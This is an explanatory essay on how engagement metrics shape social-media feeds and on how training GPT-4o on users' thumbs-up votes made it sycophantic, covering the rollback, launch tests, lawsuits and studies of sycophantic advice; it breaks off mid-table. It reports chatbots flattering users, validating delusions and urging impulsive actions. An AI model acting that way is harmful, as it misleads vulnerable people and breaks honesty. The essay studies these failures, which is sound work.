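But a divisive post can attract many comments. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

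BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in complaining, since they depended on Facebook to reach people, but Facebook's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own data. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Goodhart's law applied to the people who wrote posts as well as the software that ranked them. Unlike a hired rater who prefers long answers, a feed that ranks arguments highly changes what other people write, because it gives every publisher a reason to start arguments.

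Users' responses to the change were mixed. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a company test that year which found that the change had raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. The paper also cites a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being, the benefit Zuckerberg had promised.

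Facebook staff proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests on political and health content reduced the spread of false information, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff suggested extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the metric Facebook had introduced to improve users' well-being. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

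Facebook gave every emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the company eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called the coverage misleading, since Facebook's engineers had to give the new emojis some weight and these seemed to express stronger feelings than a like. That is a reasonable defence of the original weight, but a less reasonable one of keeping "angry" in the formula after the 2019 finding.

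Facebook disputed the wider criticism. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the newspaper had ascribed false motives to its staff and that some proposed fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. A spokesman told the newspaper that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The internal documents support the narrower claim that the ranking made the feed angrier, which could be true even if Facebook was right on these points.

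### Impulse and considered choice

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can misread its users even if it wants only to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who relies on revealed preference refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

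A simple calculation shows how consumption can mislead. Suppose each post in one feed is worth 1 to the user, who has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each post. On average the user views 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 posts. In another feed each post is worth 3 but the chance of continuing is 0.5, so the user views 2. If each view costs 1.2 in time that the user could have spent on something else, the feeds yield:

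10 × (1 − 1.2) = −2

2 × (3 − 1.2) = 3.6

The user would be better off with the shorter feed, but a company that maximises views would choose the longer one.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for the possibility that people might stop opening a feed if they realised it left them worse off. They treat the user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self goes on to read another post whenever the last one appeals to it. The considered self decides whether to open the feed, and can end the visit only when the impulsive self doesn't take over.

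Let v be the average value of a post while the considered self is interested, and W the value of the time it takes. Let q be the chance that this interest survives each post, and p the chance that impulse carries the user on to the next. For someone who visits:

average posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The terms with (1 − q) cover the posts the user wants to see. The terms with (1 − p) cover posts the user views on impulse after losing interest, which take up time without benefiting the user. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give the following results.

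| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Made more interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Made harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the number of views. Making the feed more interesting also doubles the benefit, while making it harder to stop removes the benefit. If p rises any further, the benefit turns negative and the user quits. A company watching only the length of visits would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

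Return visits are better evidence, because the considered self chooses them. But in this model people keep coming back as long as the benefit is slightly above zero, so return visits don't show whether a feed is very good or barely worth the time. A company that judged its chatbot by how often users returned would face the same limitation.

The model is theoretical. It assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, but someone who scrolls through silly videos after a hard day may have no regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that the same post can appeal to impulse and be worth seeing. When the two qualities go together, a more engaging feed benefits users up to a point and harms them beyond it. That point depends on the content, so a company needs evidence other than visit length to find it.

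### What Twitter users said they wanted

The obvious way to get that evidence is to ask people. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers took the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

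The table gives the difference between Twitter's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. A value of 0.5 means the difference was half the typical spread of those tweets.

| Participants' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
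| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's selection also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to a site that cheers them up.

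Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Their behaviour therefore contradicted their stated preferences for political tweets, but weakly agreed with them for tweets in general, so engagement is not simply the reverse of what people want.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from each person's stated preferences by re-ranking the roughly 20 tweets that person had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets a person had rated equally, hostile content fell greatly without an increase in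 tweets from the reader's own side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past. The re-ranked feed also drew from only 20 tweets, so it had little chance of including civil posts by political opponents.

### Why companies still rely on engagement

Engagement data costs almost nothing to collect, companies have huge quantities of it, and it contains real information, since people tend to interact with friends they care about. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed does. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram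 over three months.

In the same experiment, the chronological feed also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%. Facebook's usual ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement, and the quality measures probably kept many of those posts out, so the result isn't clear evidence in favour of ranking by engagement.

Surveys have their own problems. Companies can ask about only a tiny fraction of posts, so they train models to predict what users would have said about the rest. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, and so explained only about 4% of the variation. The wording matters too, since asking users whether a post angers them can produce quite different results from asking whether it would anger people in general. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything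 below a 4.

A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it expects. Former Facebook employees said the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Facebook may have been right to demote the posts it did, but a survey chosen this way mainly legitimizes a decision the company has already made, and is weak evidence of what users would have asked for.

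### What surveys and quality signals added

Many platforms now combine engagement with quality signals, which score a post the same way for every viewer, for example on whether its headline is clickbait. Some of these scores come directly from hired raters and others from models trained on raters' labels, so the platforms again rely partly on the people whom engagement seemed to replace.

Two examples in the workshop report suggest that quality signals can also benefit the company, but slowly. Facebook removed some of these signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison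 group. Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks, and a test that short would have pointed to the wrong decision in both cases.

Survey answers helped with narrower goals. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether people would call a political post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another analysis, counting small negative signals, such as clicking the X to dismiss a post, reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and slightly increased how often people said posts were worth their time.

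Several platforms said that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Much of what they report comes from leaked documents or from the companies' own staff, so outsiders can't easily check it. Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation also changed little in experiments, usually by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

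### Field experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit

Those small effects might mean that ranking has little influence on people's attitudes, but an experiment on X suggests another explanation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026).

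*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

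One likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, users of the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed afterwards. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram could have missed such an effect because they switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it. The same process could have affected the chronological tweets in Milli and colleagues' comparison, because Twitter's past recommendations had influenced whom participants followed.

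The experiment detected no effect on which party people supported. It also does not show that engagement favours conservatives in general, since the result may depend on who was posting on X in 2023 and on other features of X's algorithm.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different ranking could do better. For up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election, 9,386 people using a browser extension saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides, an approach that X's Community Notes applies to fact-checking. Another added articles from credible news sources.

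On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but the gap has widened by only about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found effects on three, so the fall in polarisation could be partly due to chance, though an earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a similar fall. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see the normal feeds on their phones, which may have weakened its effects. For a company, the most useful result is probably that time spent changed little,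 because lost engagement was the reason Zuckerberg gave for limiting a fix in 2020.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have begun to consider whether companies can be held liable for designing for engagement. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

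The jury did not treat heavy use as proof that the user was getting what she wanted. An appeal court may disagree, and one person's case can't establish how often such designs cause harm.

Design also shapes the behaviour companies measure. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document, from a lawsuit Massachusetts brought in 2023, about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. A company that inferred preferences from behaviour would reach very different estimates of how many users wanted to hide likes, depending on which default it had chosen.

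## How GPT-4o was trained on its users' votes

A chatbot company can count how often people come back, as a social media company does, and it can also ask them to vote on each answer. ChatGPT does this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. In April 2025 OpenAI added those votes to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

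OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training and testing in much more detail. Several months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported how events looked from inside the company in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

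### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

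Staff watched the early usage data over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

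### Two changes that were worse together

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once. Some depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, some on whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and some on whether users like it. The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new reward from users' votes probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

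OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but a simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the vote reward scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. If the primary reward has weight p and the vote reward has weight v, then:

candid answer's advantage = 0.5p − 0.8v

The advantage becomes negative when v is more than 0.625 times p (0.5/0.8). The table below shows what happens if a company adds the votes, weakens the primary reward, or does both. The last column uses the amplification formula from the InstructGPT case, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

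| Change | p | v | Candid answer's advantage | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | 99% |
| Votes added | 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 73% |
| Primary reward weakened | 0.7 | 0 | +0.35 | 97% |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 38% |

Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. A company that tests its changes one at a time could therefore approve both. A test for sycophancy would have shown the fall from 99% to 73% in this example, but OpenAI's launch process had no such test.

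Users' votes are likely to favour flattery because users judge answers to their own questions, without instructions, and usually before they can find out whether the advice was any good. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's questions, and they had instructions about truthfulness. If a user asks ChatGPT about her business plan, her thumbs-down is still useful, since it generally means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because she may be approving of the advice or just enjoying the praise.

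### Local user preference optimization

Other user votes probably shaped GPT-4o before the thumbs did. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, describes an internal shift from professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's answers towards training on users' feedback. The blogger ziyunli quotes the article's technical details in a post of the same title. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices. People involved in the training said staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

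According to the same passages, early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals did not do much better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on those signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that the effect on daily users was "a 'wow' bump" rather than a small, statistically significant one.

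These claims come from unnamed people, but they fit OpenAI's description of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an "additional" reward. If the claims are right, training already relied on users' approval before the April update, which increased that reliance. That would help explain why going back one version did not solve the problem.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. These were automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, safety tests, trials by in-house experts and a small A/B test, in which some users get the new model and the company compares their behaviour with other users'.

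The automated tests gave good results because none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than sycophancy toward ordinary users, such as someone asking for an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it had not made this work part of the launch process. It can hardly blame the omission on a lack of foresight. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

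The A/B test compared a handful of candidates, including one that staff came to call HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI itself has said only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it.

This result was much weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up votes. A model that learns to win votes by flattering people will also win votes from the people who test it. The A/B test could therefore show that the training had worked as designed, but not that votes were a good measure of what helped users. To show that, OpenAI needed evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

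OpenAI says that some of its in-house experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

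Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, the people who approved the launch could have known exactly what was wrong. OpenAI says it weighed the experts' subjective concerns against the positive test results and wrongly decided to launch because of the good signals from users.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That is a fair criticism of this launch, but always following experts' instincts would be a poor rule. Testers have tastes of their own, and Model Behavior had spent years turning ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm and empathetic friend. It would have been better to test the experts' objection, for example by giving HH and the previous version a few dozen bad business plans and counting how often each one praised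 them.

The public noticed within a day or two what the A/B testers had missed, probably in part because people who share their conversations online can compare them. Someone who is told that her idea is brilliant may well believe it, but she will probably stop when she sees that ChatGPT has told everyone else the same thing. An A/B test collects each person's reaction separately, so participants can't make that comparison. The people who complained were also, according to the Times, OpenAI's most vocal users, and they may have been better than most at spotting flattery.

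### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI said the version it restored had "more balanced behavior". This version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. After HH's release, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

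HH reached the public for only a few days, so it can't explain the crises that people had with ChatGPT throughout that spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they make it a mistake to treat the incident as over on 29 April, since GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

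Later that year OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't measure harm caused by the chatbot, because some people in any group that large will have psychosis. But a problem that affects such a small share of users would hardly change the average result of an A/B test, even if the model made it much worse.

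### Return visits as a target

OpenAI says that it does not try to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the same post, OpenAI said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

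The two aims are compatible up to a point. Someone who gets a clear explanation of her lab results in two minutes may well return with her next question. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of social media, return visits are also better evidence than time spent, but the model assumes that users can tell whether their visits were worthwhile. If a chatbot wrongly convinces someone that she has made a scientific breakthrough, she is likely to think her visits are worthwhile and keep coming back.

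Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. This was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update to GPT-4o, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company.

Increasing use of the chatbot remained a goal at OpenAI after the rollback. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack messages. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim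 as "healthy engagement".

In a December memo, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more on the kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. The phrase could have other meanings, since reports of factual errors are user signals too, and the memo doesn't show how engineers later set the weights. But seven months after OpenAI blamed users' feedback for its mistake, Altman clearly still saw that feedback as a way to compete.

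### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health. Some users hated it and called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

At a dinner that month, Altman said OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wanted, but not so much that those in fragile mental states "get exploited accidentally" (Fortune, 2025). But most people who missed GPT-4o were probably not in a crisis. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that users without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model, and argues that companies should give people at least several months to move to a new one.

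These users' preference deserves more weight than a thumbs-up because they had tried both models, had time to think, and were paying for the service. The reasons they gave OpenAI (2026) included GPT-4o's warmth and its help generating creative ideas, which are real benefits. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on what pleased its users, so we would expect them to be attached to it even if the training had gone wrong. Their protest shows that they valued the model, but we can't tell from it whether the model was good for them.

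OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own products. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. The figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers, and most users don't pay.

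Feedback from GPT-4o's supporters shaped the next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Unlike votes on single answers, these settings let someone who knows that she enjoys praise too much choose a candid style in advance, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest might ask the host to take the crisps away. But the people most vulnerable to flattery may choose the friendliest setting, so a company still has to decide how far any setting may go in agreeing with false beliefs.

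### Launch tests and user signals since the rollback

In its second account of the incident, OpenAI promised to add tests of sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests looked good and the evidence of those problems was only qualitative. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

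Outsiders can check only some of this. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced test sets for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, still includes results on both subjects. By then OpenAI also used simulated users to create long conversations, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. But the report has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell how the models did on any sycophancy test or what result would have blocked the launch.

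One result in the report presented OpenAI with a choice like the one it faced in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the larger of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's safety policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. But it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, so it launched the model and said it would investigate why the two tests gave different results.

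There are good reasons not to treat this as the same mistake. The test with real users looked for harmful responses this time, not just for signs that people liked the model. OpenAI also made the simulated conversations deliberately difficult, and a default model from earlier in the year scored only 81.6% on them. Still, dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so a short live test could easily miss an increase. OpenAI again went with the live test, and outsiders can't judge whether that was the right decision without more detail about the test.

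OpenAI has not published how much weight it currently gives users' votes in training, but two documents give examples of how it has used signals from users since the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, software that decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included which responses users preferred, when users switched models themselves, and measured correctness. So users' preferences were still a training signal three months after the rollback, though for a narrower decision than how to talk to people.

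The report on GPT-5.6 describes a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI built a test set from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and an AI judge with web access checked the new models' claims. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than an earlier default model. OpenAI uses the complaints to choose which conversations to test, and the judge uses other evidence to decide what is true, so a model can't improve its score by making users happier. However, this approach does little about flattery, because people rarely complain about praise they believe.

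### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August after finding that he had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and allege that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations but did not use it for self-harm. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

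A California court has since combined the case with others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that described eight of them, five of which involved deaths. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and himself. That ruling concerned the suit's overlap with the state cases, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

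State governments have made the connection to engagement more directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI misled the public about safety, but they also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

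The public record partly supports the claim about engagement. Employees say that OpenAI chose a version that brought people back more often, over the objections of the team responsible for its tone. But OpenAI withdrew that version within days despite its higher return rate, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to make the model flatter people. More plausibly, OpenAI rewarded what users liked, measured success in much the same way, and did not look for the harm until people complained, which could still count as negligence. On 1 December 2026 the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* to court.

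## What users rate highly and what serves them

Many users of GPT-4o liked answers that flattered them, but one withdrawn model isn't enough to establish how often people approve of answers that don't serve their interests. To measure that, researchers need evidence other than ratings, such as whether someone is willing to make up after a quarrel or regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote.

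### Advice about quarrels

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often want an outside view, so an adviser who simply agrees with them can do harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions (such as faking a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case.

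For the advice requests and the harmful actions, an AI judge labelled each answer, and the researchers calculated:

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

This leaves out the majority of answers, which took no explicit side. If a model approves in 250 answers out of 1,000, disapproves in 50 and stays neutral in 700, its rate is 83%, although it approved in only a quarter of its answers. The researchers' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that models also approved much more often than people when counted in other ways.

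Cheng and colleagues' headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than the advice result, because a model that chose at random would also side with half of the posters. On the advice requests, people approved of some of the actions and the models still approved far more often.

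The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments (with the analysis fixed in advance) on 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified.

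The table shows how the ratings of people who got approval differed from those of people who got disapproval.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +15% | +9% |

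Approving replies also raised trust by 6–9% in the first and third experiments, and made people 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. We also don't know who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and someone who had done nothing wrong had no reason to apologise. In the imagined conflicts, though, uninvolved people had judged the poster to be wrong, and participants still gave higher marks to the reply that said otherwise.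 All these measures came straight after the conversation, so they show what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised or came back.

The experiments also tested two simple remedies, and neither worked. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone influenced people's judgement of the conflict as much as warm ones did. Telling participants that an AI had written a reply made them trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

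### Whether friends would do the same

In a published comment, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect but questions how to interpret the study. Meng points out, in passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that people flatter each other too, and that popular online comments may not reflect how people behave face to face. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic.

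In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right comparison depends on the AI's role, since people expect different things from an editor, an assistant and a neutral adviser. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel as the comparison because users often think of AI as neutral. Judgements from paid crowdworkers gave similar results. It remains an open question whether the judgements of users' friends would be closer to those of the models.

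Meng's point weakens the 49% figure, since a close friend might also have said that the user did nothing wrong. It doesn't affect the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another.

### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for three ways a conversation could "disempower" someone. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

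| Risk | A severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
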